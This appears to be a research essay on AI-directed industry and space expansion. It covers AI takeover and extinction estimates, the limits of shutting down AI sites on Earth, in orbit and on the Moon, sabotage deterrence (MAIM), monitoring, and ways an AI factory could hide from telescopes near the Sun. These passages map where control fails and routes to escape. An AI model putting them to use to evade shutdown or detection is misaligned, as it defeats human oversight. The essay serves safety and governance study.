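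One objection Davidson finds fairly convincing is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside any one country, so AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. Foreign factories would then build many of the new robots. To stop this, a government would have to block sales its own companies wanted to make. Davidson thinks a group that had seized power in a coup, or an alliance trying to outgrow its enemies, might do so.

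In a comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a reader argued that even a small nation could outgrow the rest with a head start of years, or perhaps months, provided that nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. A country with 1% of world output would need 6.6 more doublings than everyone else to match their combined output. That means a head start of 6.6 years if output doubles every year, or under seven months if it doubles every month. The trade condition would be hard to meet, since a small country is unlikely to have its own chip industry.

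Davidson makes a similar calculation for a single company. If it had $1 trillion of equipment that doubled every month, after nine months it would have $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion owned by everyone else. If the equipment doubled once a year, it would have only $1.7 trillion after the same nine months. Davidson at first thought monthly doubling was unlikely, but later found it more plausible if AI had already greatly improved its own software.

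In these cases space could make a lead last, though it plays no part in creating it. On Earth, growth eventually runs into limits on land and energy, and other countries catch up. A country that had 90% of world output when it reached those limits might slowly lose its advantage. If it took 90% of the Solar System's resources while it was ahead, it could keep that share indefinitely. Davidson does not settle whether the leader could take a larger share of those resources than it has of world output. Unless doubling times fall to a few months or someone can shut rivals out, expansion into space is more likely to lock in an existing lead than to create a new one.

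That still adds some danger, because a permanent advantage removes the time that a temporary one on Earth leaves for governments to change and rivals to recover.

### Whether a hostile AI would leave people alone

People who are less worried about AI sometimes argue that space makes conflict unnecessary, because the Solar System is so large that an AI system that wanted resources could get them elsewhere and spare Earth.

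In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an AI system that cared nothing about people would have no reason to leave a gap for them in its swarm of solar collectors, however little sunlight it would lose. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. He compares this to $77 of a $170 billion fortune, which a billionaire does not hand to a stranger just because he can afford it.

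Leaving Earth its sunlight would also mean giving up somewhat more light than this share suggests. The Sun is about 1.4 million km across, so a swarm at Mercury's distance would need a moving gap about 850,000 km wide to give Earth full sunlight. The gap would take up roughly 0.0014% of the swarm's area, though collectors farther out could catch most of the light that passed through it and missed Earth.

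Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, adds that the system could use Earth and space at once. It could burn living things for fuel while it built the swarm, and Earth would freeze when the swarm blocked the sunlight. He recalls that a square metre of living matter holds about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight delivers in a day. If so, burning it would gain the system only about ten days' worth of sunlight. His other, stronger reason is that people who had built one superintelligent system could build another, so leaving them free would be risky.

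These arguments apply to a system that is completely indifferent to people. A commenter on Soares's essay accepts that such a system might kill everyone, but argues that even a slight preference for keeping people alive could be enough to save them. Keeping Earth habitable might delay the system's expansion by about a month, so it would give up only a minuscule part of what it would eventually own. Ryan Greenblatt makes the same case in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* and estimates that the system would give up well under a billionth of its long-run resources. He thinks AI systems that took over would more likely than not have some small motive to keep people alive. He still gives a 15% chance that industrial expansion after a takeover would cause human extinction, and a 25% chance of extinction from all causes.

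Both replies have the same exception, a race between several AI systems. Suppose one of two equal competitors pauses for a month to protect people. If their industry doubles every year, the pause reduces that system's final share from 50% to 48.6%. If it doubles every month, the share falls to 33%. A delay that hardly matters to a single ruler could be too much for a competitor, so the faster the industry grows, the less anyone should rely on an AI's slight preference for protecting people.

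Levin doubts that people would die merely as a side effect of industry, because they would fight back (*John Clark Levin's Shortform*). He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. His point matters most in the early years, when the machines still depend on mines and factories that people can attack. The first equipment for any space industry has to come from Earth, so an AI system would probably have to deal with people before it could leave.

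### Moving industry away from people

A more hopeful version of the argument is that people should encourage AI systems to leave. If data centres, mines and factories moved into space, AI and humanity would no longer compete for the same land and water, and it might be easier for a system to settle elsewhere than to fight.

Separation would remove at least one source of harm, waste heat. Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. If people and machines used 1% as much energy as Earth gets from the Sun, the waste heat alone would warm the planet by about 0.7 °C. That much energy is roughly 95 times present use, an increase of between six and seven doublings. Industry would reach that level in less than seven years if its energy use doubled every year, and in about 13 years if it doubled every two years.

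But moving into space would probably not bring peace. Countries are already preparing to fight there. *Can Space Be Disrupted Like the Strait of Hormuz?*, an analysis from the American policy institute CSIS, says Russia has been accused of developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites and is reportedly considering another weapon that would release thousands of dense pellets into low orbits. No country has yet used a destructive weapon against another's satellite, but countries would have more to gain from attacking if a rival's whole industry were in space.

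Separation also puts the industry out of people's reach. The plan would be safest if the machines in space still depended on chips from Earth. It would be most dangerous if they could make everything they needed (complete closure), because people would have given up their access to a system that no longer depended on them.

### Probes to other stars

Stone gives the third contest little weight because whoever controlled the Sun's energy could probably decide who left for the stars. The amount of energy needed for a launch supports his view. Launching one of Armstrong and Sandberg's slowest probes, which weighs 35 tonnes and travels at half the speed of light, would take as much energy as people now use in about 1.7 years. A swarm covering 0.1% of the sphere could supply that much in less than a hundredth of a second.

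Yet sending such probes would be harder to reverse than building a swarm. A swarm needs continuous maintenance, as Centauri Dreams notes in an article on the astronomer Lacki's work, so people could disrupt the industry that maintains it or damage the swarm directly. A probe needs nothing from home and is soon out of reach, because a pursuer at the same speed would never catch up. A radio signal would, but slowly if the probe is fast, and it could stop only a probe that still follows commands. When the probe arrives, it builds factories and a new swarm, which can send out more probes. Stone also expects a settled star system to be easier to defend than to attack, so a second fleet sent to undo the first would probably fail.

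The table gives Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for reaching every galaxy within range. The last column shows how long a recall signal sent one year after launch would take to catch a probe.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Rocket used for braking | Launch energy with a 30-gram replicator | Launch energy with a 500-tonne replicator | Time for the signal to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nuclear fission | 30 minutes of a full swarm's output | 938 years | 1 year |
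| 80% | Nuclear fusion | 6 hours | 11,400 years | 4 years |
| 99% | Antimatter | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years | 99 years |

The "six hours" of the paper's title therefore depends on a self-copying machine that weighs 30 grams, including its AI. Armstrong and Sandberg justify this weight by comparing the machine to acorns, which grow into large structures from about a gram. Their upper limit of 500 tonnes comes from a detailed 1980 design that would need 500 years to copy itself. Nobody has built a replicator of either size that works from raw rock.

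The journey also needs several technologies that don't exist. Launchers would have to accelerate probes to a large fraction of the speed of light, and each probe would have to carry its own rocket to slow down. Armstrong and Sandberg concede that their assumed efficiency for fission rockets is the least conservative part of the design. At 99% of light speed, a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram would hit with the force of a grenade, so they would send 40 probes to each galaxy and expect to lose most of them. Even the nearest star system, Alpha Centauri, is more than four light years away, and Stone notes that getting there in much less than a century looks extremely hard. The electronics would also have to survive the whole trip, which Marinko doubted.

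Expansion beyond Earth would be irreversible only if a probe could establish a permanent settlement after it arrived. That would require complete closure, meaning that its replicator could make everything it needs to copy itself, because any help would be years away.

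## Testing whether people could still shut it down

Whether people could still reach an AI-directed industry to shut it down depends largely on where its sites are. No one could reach a probe on its way to another star, but the industry's first sites will be much closer.

### Four settings compared

The times in this table are rough estimates. They apply only if people know where the site is and somebody has the legal authority to order a shutdown.

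| Setting | Switch off | Cut power or supplies | Seize | Destroy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary site on Earth | Minutes | Hours or days for power, years for chips | Hours or days | Hours or days |
| Hardened or remote site on Earth | Minutes, with help from inside | Days to years, depending on its stocks | Days to months | Days to months, with doubtful results |
| Earth orbit | Minutes, if the satellites still obey commands | Years, by stopping launches | Impractical for a large fleet | Hours for one satellite, far longer for thousands |
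| The Moon and beyond | Seconds to hours, if the machines still obey | Years, or never if closure is complete | Years | Years |

Switching an AI system off is usually the quickest way to stop it, but it is also the first option people would lose if the system took control of the site. At an ordinary data centre, staff can open a circuit breaker by hand. Nobody can do that on a satellite, so shutting it down depends on its software executing the command.

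Cutting off supplies works only while closure is incomplete, so an industry that made everything it needed would remove this option.

The settings also differ in who could act and in how much harm they would do to others.

| Setting | Who has the means | Damage to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary site on Earth | The owner, the power company, the police, most armed forces | Loss of services that run there, and deaths if the site has staff |
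| Hardened or remote site on Earth | The owner and the host government, or a few foreign armed forces | Small if nobody else uses the site, but an attack from abroad could start a war |
| Earth orbit | The operator, launch companies, and the four countries that have destroyed satellites in tests | Debris that endangers other satellites |
| The Moon and beyond | Whoever sends the supplies, and eventually a few space agencies | Little on Earth, unless people rely on what the site makes |

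### Data centres under attack

The best evidence about ordinary sites comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that on the second day, drones hit two of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and a nearby strike damaged another in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, the Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, considered these strikes the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider.

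Amazon divides its UAE region into three "availability zones", groups of data centres that are supposed to fail independently. The strikes knocked out two of them. A power cut at one site, prompted by the risk of fire, stopped more services (Tom's Hardware, *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war*). Banks and payment systems in the region suffered outages (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*).

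In mid-September, Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline (Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

These strikes are strong evidence that a medium-sized military power can put ordinary data centres out of action for months with drones, but much weaker evidence that anyone could stop an AI system this way. Amazon's data centres elsewhere kept running, and a system with copies in them would have lost only a small part of its computing power. Iran was also attacking other countries' infrastructure. A government that had to knock out its own banks might hesitate longer, giving the system time to make more copies.

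The attacks have already changed plans for new sites. The UAE had intended to build a 5-gigawatt AI campus covering ten square miles near Abu Dhabi. In September, six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the government was revising it because of the war (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). The new plan is for a network of smaller, hardened sites, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). The government is also considering putting some infrastructure underground (Warner, *UAE infrastructure moves underground*, 2026).

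A 5-gigawatt project would be hard to bury in one place because nearly all of its power becomes heat. Removing that heat with water would mean warming about 120 tonnes by 10 °C every second, nearly twice the average flow of the Thames through London. If the UAE split the project into 50 sites of 100 megawatts, each would need only about 2.4 tonnes a second. Splitting up a project therefore makes it easier to bury as well as harder to hit.

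### Buried and undersea sites

In June 2025, American bombers attacked Iran's buried uranium enrichment plants with 14 of the heaviest conventional bombs in existence. The main target, Fordow, lies deep inside a mountain. Only the United States had these bombs and an aircraft in service that could deliver them. American intelligence initially estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. International inspectors could not establish what had happened to more than 400 kg of highly enriched uranium.

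The attack showed that depth alone does not put a site beyond the reach of the strongest air force, and that attackers can be very unsure what they have achieved. A buried data centre would be easier to disable than Fordow in one respect, because it needs far more electricity and cooling, and the cables and pipes have to reach the surface somewhere. But the AI model would be much easier to save than the uranium, since a copy of its weights fits on a few portable drives.

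Several companies already run data centres underground, though mainly for security and cheap cooling. Pionen occupies a former civil-defence shelter under Stockholm, and Lefdal is in a former mine on the Norwegian coast. Both would be hard to bomb, but cutting their power would be easy because they rely on the public grid.

Thick walls also do little against a determined host government. In 2019, after years of investigation, several hundred German police officers raided the CyberBunker, a data centre that hosted criminal websites from a former military bunker, and seized its servers. Its operators did not defend it by force, but an AI system with armed robots might.

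In 2018, Microsoft lowered a sealed container with 855 servers onto the seabed off Orkney, in Scotland, and left it there for two years, where nobody could visit it. Six of the servers failed, compared with 8 out of 135 in a similar group on land. The test is good evidence that computers can run for a couple of years without maintenance. It provides little evidence about whether people could still shut down a site they can't visit, because the container got its power and data connection through a cable from the shore.

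None of these sites makes its own replacement parts, so people outside would only have to wait.

### Satellites and the Moon

Satellites are hard to reach but easy to find, because they follow predictable paths and cannot hide behind anything. They also have large solar panels and radiators that a small fragment can puncture. China, India, Russia and the United States have each destroyed at least one of their own satellites in a test. But shooting down a hundred thousand would take a huge number of interceptors and fill the orbits with wreckage.

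A gentler option is to block the satellites' radio and laser links to the ground, which would leave the computers running but cut them off from robots and customers on Earth. People could also stop launching replacements, and a fleet would then lose about half its computing power in seven years.

The wreckage could harm people's own access to space. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) estimates how much debris it would take to stop rockets from leaving Earth. If n is the number of dangerous fragments per cubic metre, σ the area of the rocket that they can hit, v the speed of the collision and T the time the rocket spends among them, the expected number of fatal hits is

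E = n × σ × v × T,

and the chance of getting through is e^(−E). At present E is about 0.0000005, or one lost rocket in two million launches, mostly because a rocket crosses the crowded orbits in about eight minutes.

Debris could also multiply as fragments hit satellites and create more fragments. Even if this made space 500,000 times as dangerous, E would be only 0.25. About 78% of rockets would get through, so each successful launch would cost roughly 28% more.

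Someone who put debris in orbit on purpose could do more harm. On Forethought's most pessimistic assumptions, each kilogram raises E by 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. Reaching an E of 10, at which only one rocket in 22,000 gets through, would take about 59,000 tonnes of debris, or about four times the mass of everything now in orbit. (Forethought gives a tenth of this amount, apparently because of an error in converting kilograms to tonnes.) Launching 59,000 tonnes would take about 390 Starship flights, or nearly three years of launches at the rate American site approvals allowed in May 2026.

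Forethought expects the true amount to be perhaps 10 to 1,000 times larger, since not every fragment would be the most harmful size or destroy what it hit. More rockets would get through if they had thin layered shields like those on the International Space Station. Very fine debris falls out of orbit quickly, so the attacker would have to keep replacing it. Other countries would notice the launches and could attack the launch sites.

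Satellites are far more vulnerable to debris than rockets. A rocket exposes about 100 square metres to debris for 500 seconds, while a typical satellite exposes about one square metre all year, so the satellite's risk over a year is roughly 600 times the rocket's risk per launch. Debris would therefore destroy an orbital data centre long before it stopped anyone from leaving Earth. Creating debris might work as a way to shut down AI in orbit, but it would also destroy the satellites that people use for communication, weather forecasts and checking arms-control agreements.

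People could currently stop a factory on the Moon by no longer sending it supplies, because every design for a lunar industry starts with imported electronics. If the factory no longer needed imports, people would have to send a mission to seize or destroy it. The flight takes only days, but no country is known to have a weapon designed to do this, and building a spacecraft for a new kind of mission usually takes years. A factory on Mars would be harder to stop, since good launch opportunities come only every 26 months and the trip takes more than half a year.

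A lunar factory would be hard to hide, and there would be few others at first. It would be most vulnerable while it was small, so anyone who planned to stop it would need to have a mission ready before it grew.

### How much protection fifty sites give

Suppose an industry on Earth has 50 sites, and each has a 5% chance of surviving an attack. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one survives is

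1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

An attack that would destroy any given site 95% of the time therefore has only an 8% chance of destroying them all.

The sites' chances of survival are rarely independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the attackers have found every site and none survives. Otherwise, each site has a 10% chance of surviving. Each site's overall chance is still 5%, but the probability that at least one survives falls from 92% to about 50%. Amazon's zones had a similar weakness. They could lose power or catch fire separately, but all were within range of the same drones. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* describes the loss as exposing the limits of this kind of redundancy.

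The industry may not be able to continue even if a site survives. If the 50 sites are data centres, they also need plants that make chips, power equipment and spare parts. The figures in the table are for a case where each plant independently has a 5% chance of surviving and the industry needs at least one plant of each kind.

| Plants that supply the 50 data centres | Chance that the industry can continue |
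|---|---|
| None needed | 92% |
| One chip plant | 5% |
| Three chip plants | 13% |
| Three plants each for chips, power equipment and spare parts | 0.3% |
| Fifty plants each for chips, power equipment and spare parts | 73% |

To get back to 92% with all four kinds of facility, the industry would need about 77 of each. Today's AI industry is closest to the second and third rows, since it has many data centres but very few plants that can make its chips.

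Losing the chip plants they all depend on would not stop the surviving data centres at once. They could keep running for years, until their chips wore out, and people would have to prevent anyone from rebuilding a chip plant in that time.

An industry that could copy itself would also recover. If a fraction s of it survives, including at least one of everything it needs, it returns to its old size after

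d × log₂(1/s)

years, where d is its doubling time in years. After losing 95%, it needs 4.3 doublings. People would have to repeat the attack at least every 4.3 years if the industry doubled every year, and every 4.3 months if it doubled every month. They would also have to find the new sites each time.

### When the AI has spread

Attacks on particular sites are no use if nobody knows where the AI is running. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice against a hostile system that had spread around the world. It leaves out strikes on power stations and data centres because they would be hard to carry out worldwide.

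One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, creating pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only a fairly small area, so covering even a tenth of the world's land might take about 150 explosions. Ordinary buildings block part of the pulse, and nobody can know how much equipment would fail without trying it. Other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and retaliate. The pulses would also probably wreck power grids. If the AI had shielded robots and its own power supply, the explosions might do more harm to people than to the AI.

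Shutting down the internet would do less damage, but the network has so many routes, in so many countries, that no government controls enough of them to do it. A capable AI could manage without some of the internet's central services, such as the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, because they exist mainly for human convenience. A shutdown would at best contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove every copy, without the internet to coordinate the work.

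The last option is to release other AI programs, either to use up the computing power that the hostile system needs or to hunt it down and delete it. Vermeer thinks this is relatively more likely to work, though still highly speculative. The hunting program could use whole data centres, while the hostile system might have only the computing power it could steal. But a program independent enough to win might not stay under human control, and restricting it to prevent that might make it lose.

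Vermeer concludes that none of the three is reliable and that governments should concentrate on prevention and advance planning. When people know where the targets are, he prefers more limited measures, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres or a region. The location of an AI-directed industry therefore matters a great deal, because factories and power stations are much easier to find than copies of a program. A system that came to depend on its own industry would have physical sites that people could target, at least until there were too many to shut down.

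RAND also tested how officials might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which participants played senior advisers to the American president. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, participants learned that AI agents acting on their own had caused it, had spread around the world and were taking control of factories.

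Participants in all four exercises doubted that the United States could shut down such machines on a large scale. They wanted a way to switch off particular systems and a list of what to disconnect first. Some suggested building physical off switches into the machines, since software switches might not work on a machine the AI had already taken over. Many of the machines would be imported, so foreign manufacturers would have to cooperate.

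They also needed to know who was responsible. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to prepare for war, but if an AI had launched it, they wanted China's help to stop the AI from spreading. They could not do both, and finding out who was responsible would take time.

The exercises are useful evidence of what officials think they lack, but they did not test any actual shutdown system. About a third of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and most of the rest were analysts.

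### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments might prefer to stop a rival's project long before it builds its own industry. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any attempt to gain a decisive lead in AI. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

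*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a country that alone possessed AI far more capable than people could develop weapons that nobody else could match. Its rivals could not trust it to hold back, so they would have good reason to disrupt its AI project first. If every country expects this, none gains much from racing ahead. The clearest trigger would be a project in which AI systems did all the work of designing their successors. Rivals would begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort.

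Nuclear deterrence works by threatening revenge, whereas MAIM would work by making the project fail, so it doesn't matter much whether the victim can tell who was responsible. Wildeford is more sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney have also questioned whether one country could get far enough ahead to make such attacks worthwhile, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated research could turn a lead of months into a much larger one.

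The scheme relies on AI projects being easy to sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the possibility that better security could defeat cyberattacks and covert sabotage. That would leave missile attacks as the only threat and make the situation dangerously unstable. Hardening and dispersing the sites would weaken that threat too.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that large data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, and that the supply of advanced chips would remain fragile. Hardening would also take time and money, so a country that chose it would fall behind in the race. If a country hardened its sites while refusing to negotiate, its rivals would have clear evidence of hostile intentions and could decide how to respond.

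The reply about cost is reasonable for the next few years, but the UAE's plans count against the rest of it, because a project too big to bury in one place may still be buried in parts at fifty sites. The UAE also has an obvious defensive reason to protect its data centres. After the attacks on Amazon, any government could give that reason, including one trying to dominate others, so hardening is poor evidence of that aim.

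Even successful attacks might not delay advanced AI for long. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* models a country losing most of its AI chips, and finds that physical attacks would delay advanced AI by roughly one to five years. The delay is short because chip plants keep making replacements. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing and its suppliers deliver another 100 over the next year. If an attack destroys 90 units, the country still has 110 a year later, compared with 200 without the attack. The government could make up part of the difference by giving most of the remaining chips to its leading AI company.

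In the model, attacks on the chip plants delay the project much longer, especially if they happen early. But at that point, nobody has much evidence that the project is dangerous. Later, the country already has most of the chips it needs, and an attacker would have to hit several dozen sites in a country that may have nuclear weapons.

These results apply to today's industry, in which a handful of plants supply everyone. If AI-directed factories could make their own chips at many sites, attacks on production would lose most of their advantage too. The threat of sabotage is therefore strongest well before the threshold and would be little use after it. A few years' delay could still help if governments used it to reach an agreement.

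*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that mutual threats are stable only if each side can see enough of the other's projects and can sabotage them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that seeing enough is harder than the proposal assumes. A government may act too late if it underestimates a rival's progress, or start an unnecessary war if it overestimates that progress. Dispersal makes both mistakes more likely, because a government that has found 40 of its rival's sites cannot tell whether there are 10 more.

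## Watching for the approach

To stop an AI-directed industry in time, a government has to notice it while the industry still has few sites and needs people. The four tests for the threshold (closure, labour, growth and reach) need separate measurements, and the companies that hold most of the figures have little reason to publish them.

### Measuring the four tests

| Measure | Who holds the data | Whether it is public | How it could mislead |
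|---|---|---|---|
| Human hours per wafer, per robot or per unit of electricity | Chipmakers, robot makers, power companies and their contractors | Partly. TSMC publishes its total staff and wafer output, and regulated American utilities report staff numbers at large power stations | Staff totals leave out suppliers' engineers and remote operators |
| Share of the work of making and repairing robots that robots do | Robot makers | Only when a company chooses | A company may count steps instead of hours, or leave out repairs |
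| Imported share, by mass and by value | Purchasing departments and customs offices | National totals, but rarely figures for one site | Stockpiles hide dependence, and chips weigh very little |
| Chips and industrial equipment sent off Earth | Satellite owners and launch companies | Launches are public, but full cargo lists rarely are | Total mass doesn't distinguish solar panels from machine tools |
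| Longest time a site has run without people | The site's operator | Rarely, and often in advertising | People may control the site remotely, or it may be using up stored parts |

Suppose a chip plant cuts its own staff from 3,000 to 1,500, but its equipment suppliers hire 1,200 engineers to keep the machines running. If output stays the same, labor hours per wafer appear to halve, but they fall only 10% once the suppliers' engineers are counted. The measure therefore has to include contractors and remote operators.

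Closure can look high when measured by mass but much lower when measured by value. If a factory uses 1,000 tonnes of local steel worth $1 million and 10 kg of imported chips worth another $1 million, its imports are 0.001% of the total by mass and 50% by value. Measuring by value can also mislead, because a cheap seal may be as essential as an expensive chip. A better measure is how long production would last if all deliveries stopped. Only the operator could calculate that, since it depends on how much of every imported part is in stock.

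A long run without human help is weaker evidence that a site can operate alone than it may seem. If stoppages that need human help happen at random, once every M months on average, the chance of having none in T months is e^(−T/M). A site that needs help every two months on average still has a 5% chance of running for six months without any. Showing with 95% confidence that such stoppages average at least five years apart would take 15 years without one at a single site, or six months without one at each of 30 similar sites.

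The growth test also needs the number of working chips an industry makes each year and the number it loses. Chipmakers know the first figure and data centre operators know the second, but neither group publishes its data in enough detail.

### What outsiders can see on Earth

Chip companies publish their revenue every quarter, which gives a rough idea of how much computing power the world is adding. The revenue figures don't show who ends up with the chips, because buyers can resell them or rent them out. An industry that made chips for its own use would have no sales to report.

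Grid operators know about every large new connection, although they often keep customers' names confidential. A site with its own solar panels or gas turbines may not appear in their records. Commercial satellite images can help identify such sites because they show cooling equipment, substations and new buildings. Analysts can also roughly estimate a factory's workforce by counting the cars parked outside, but this misses workers who arrive by bus. The images cannot show whether the machines inside use imported bearings.

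Customs declarations give the type, weight and value of goods that cross a border, but governments usually keep individual companies' declarations private. Public satellite registers give each satellite's orbit and general purpose but don't list its parts. To find out whether a lunar cargo included chipmaking tools, an inspector would need the owner's or launch company's records, or would have to look inside before launch.

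### Tracking objects in space

A launch to orbit is very hard to hide. Military satellites detect the heat of rocket exhaust, and the press follows most launches closely. A news list in Spaceflight Now's *Roman Space Telescope, NASA’s next ‘great observatory,’ poised for Sunday launch* (2026) records SpaceX's 100th orbital mission of the year on 21 August. Launch counts are a poor measure of industrial capacity, though, because one Starship can carry as much as several smaller rockets.

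Tracking is also good in low orbit. The US military follows objects down to about 10 cm across and publishes most of their orbits. Telescopes can follow large satellites for longer than astronomers used to assume. In *The First Observations of Moonlit Satellites*, Caddy, Catsamas and colleagues (2026) measured the International Space Station and its Chinese counterpart when they were lit only by moonlight and light reflected from Earth. They calculate that a telescope with a 0.6-metre mirror could see large satellites for most of the night, and at midnight on up to 11 nights a month. Adding daytime and twilight observations, a single site could watch them almost around the clock, weather permitting. SpaceX's planned data centre satellites should be big enough to follow easily, but a telescope can't show what their chips are doing.

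Coverage is much worse near the Moon. According to *Concurrent Space-Based Observer Placement and Scheduling for Cislunar Space Domain Awareness* (2026), people have only limited means of detecting and tracking objects there, and observers on the ground can never see the region behind the Moon. The largest radars on Earth can detect spacecraft orbiting the Moon, but each covers only a small patch of sky at a time. Small radars have far too short a range. *CisLunarSense* (2026) calculates that radio equipment on a station near the Moon could detect a one-metre object at 97 km. Comparable equipment on Earth, about 384,000 km from the Moon, could detect it at only 12 km.

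Telescopes on the ground can see that far, but spacecraft near the Moon are faint, close to its glare and constantly changing speed across the sky. Astronomers add many short exposures together, shifting each one to follow the object. If they assume a constant speed, the object's image eventually smears. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quadratic shift-and-stack for Ground-Based Optical Detection of Faint Cislunar Objects*, show that this sets a limit on the useful observing time of

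T = √(12w / a),

where w is the width of the object's blurred image and a is its acceleration across the sky. With a typical blur of 3 arcseconds, this gives about 16 minutes for a spacecraft in lunar orbit at its average acceleration, and only four minutes at its fastest.

Li and colleagues' method corrects for the acceleration and can reveal objects up to about 2.5 times fainter. In a test on the Chinese spacecraft Tiandu-1, the picture kept improving for 46 minutes, compared with 29 for the older method. But Tiandu-1 was a known spacecraft, and to find an unknown one, a computer has to try many combinations of speed and acceleration.

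Telescopes in space could fill some of the gaps. *Small-Body Science with the Nautilus Space Observatory* (2026) proposes five to eight, each with a mirror about 50 cm wide, to watch for natural objects as small as a metre across. They could presumably see spacecraft too. Until something like this exists, observers could see cargo leave Earth and then lose track of it near the Moon.

### What waste heat would reveal

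Like an orbital data centre, a factory in space has to give off its waste heat as infrared light. An ideal one-sided radiator at absolute temperature T needs an area of

A = P / (σT⁴)

to get rid of P watts, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. One gigawatt at 300 kelvin (27 °C) therefore needs about 2.2 square kilometres.

No telescope now surveys the sky for heat at the most useful wavelengths. NASA's NEOWISE measured heat from over 150,000 asteroids in 2010, but it stopped operating in 2024. The James Webb Space Telescope is far more sensitive, but its field of view is so small that astronomers would need to know where to point it. Ground surveys detect reflected sunlight instead, and by 2023 they had found only about 40% of the near-Earth objects more than 140 metres across.

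That estimate comes from Mainzer, Masiero and colleagues (2023), in *The Near-Earth Object Surveyor Mission*, which describes NEOWISE's replacement. NEO Surveyor will have a 50 cm infrared telescope. NASA (2026) was still building it in late October, and NASA does not plan to launch it before September 2027. At wavelengths of 6 to 10 micrometres it has to detect sources as faint as 110 to 280 microjanskys, depending on how much dust glows in the background. If a source gives off heat equally in all directions, the telescope can detect it out to a distance of

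d = ½ √(A × B / F),

where B is the radiator's brightness per unit area at the telescope's wavelength and F is the faintest detectable signal. The table gives the results for a one-gigawatt factory at a wavelength of 8 micrometres. One astronomical unit (AU) is the distance from Earth to the Sun.

| Radiator temperature | Radiator area | Detection distance |
|---|---|---|
| 300 kelvin | 2.2 km² | 4.1 to 6.5 AU |
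| 200 kelvin | 11 km² | 2.1 to 3.3 AU |
| 150 kelvin | 35 km² | 0.8 to 1.3 AU |
| 100 kelvin | 176 km² | 0.09 to 0.15 AU |

NEO Surveyor could detect the factory anywhere in the part of the main asteroid belt that it can observe, if the factory's radiators were at 300 kelvin. Cooler radiators would make the factory harder to find, but they would have to be enormous. The builders could also point one-sided radiators away from Earth, but a telescope placed elsewhere could still detect the heat.

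Small factories would escape notice. Detection distance rises with the square root of power, so Metzger's 64-kilowatt starting set would be visible only within about 5 to 8 million km. Its power use would reach a gigawatt after 14 doublings and match humanity's current energy use after about 14 more. If it doubled every year, detection at one gigawatt would come about 14 years before that point.

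Recognising a dot as a factory is harder than detecting it. *Visual-band brightnesses of Near Earth Objects* (2024) predicts that NEO Surveyor will find 100,000 to 200,000 near-Earth asteroids more than 25 metres across and report its observations within three days. A dark asteroid one kilometre wide, at Earth's distance from the Sun, absorbs about a gigawatt of sunlight and gives it off as heat. Solar panels on its surface would barely change that total, because the rock already absorbs most of the sunlight that hits it. The total would rise noticeably only if the collectors spread beyond the asteroid's outline or the factory used nuclear power.

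A radiator at 300 kelvin would look too warm to be rock, which is at about 170 to 240 kelvin in the middle of the asteroid belt. But measuring its temperature requires a second reading at shorter wavelengths, where NEO Surveyor could detect a gigawatt radiator only within about 1.6 to 2.1 AU. A steady rise in brightness from year to year would be a better clue. The telescope will return to the same part of the sky after about two weeks, so astronomers could look for this rise in data they already plan to collect.

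### Hiding from telescopes

Stone puts the chance of disguising the start of a Dyson swarm at only about 20%, but suggests two ways to do it. Collectors about a millimetre thick would be almost invisible from Earth if edge-on, and the Sun's glare would hide an asteroid mine on its far side.

The first method fails easily. A square kilometre of collector turned one degree from edge-on shows as much area as an asteroid 150 metres wide, about the size NEO Surveyor is meant to find. The collector also can't stay edge-on to us for long, because it has to face the Sun while it and the Earth both move.

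The sky near the Sun is a much better hiding place. NEO Surveyor will look no closer than 45° to the Sun, so at any moment it cannot see half of Earth's orbit. An asteroid in a circular orbit 1% larger than Earth's would take about 34 years to drift through the hidden half. Collectors near Mercury's orbit would never come into view, because from Earth they always appear within about 28° of the Sun. Telescopes on the ground can look closer to the Sun at twilight, but only briefly.

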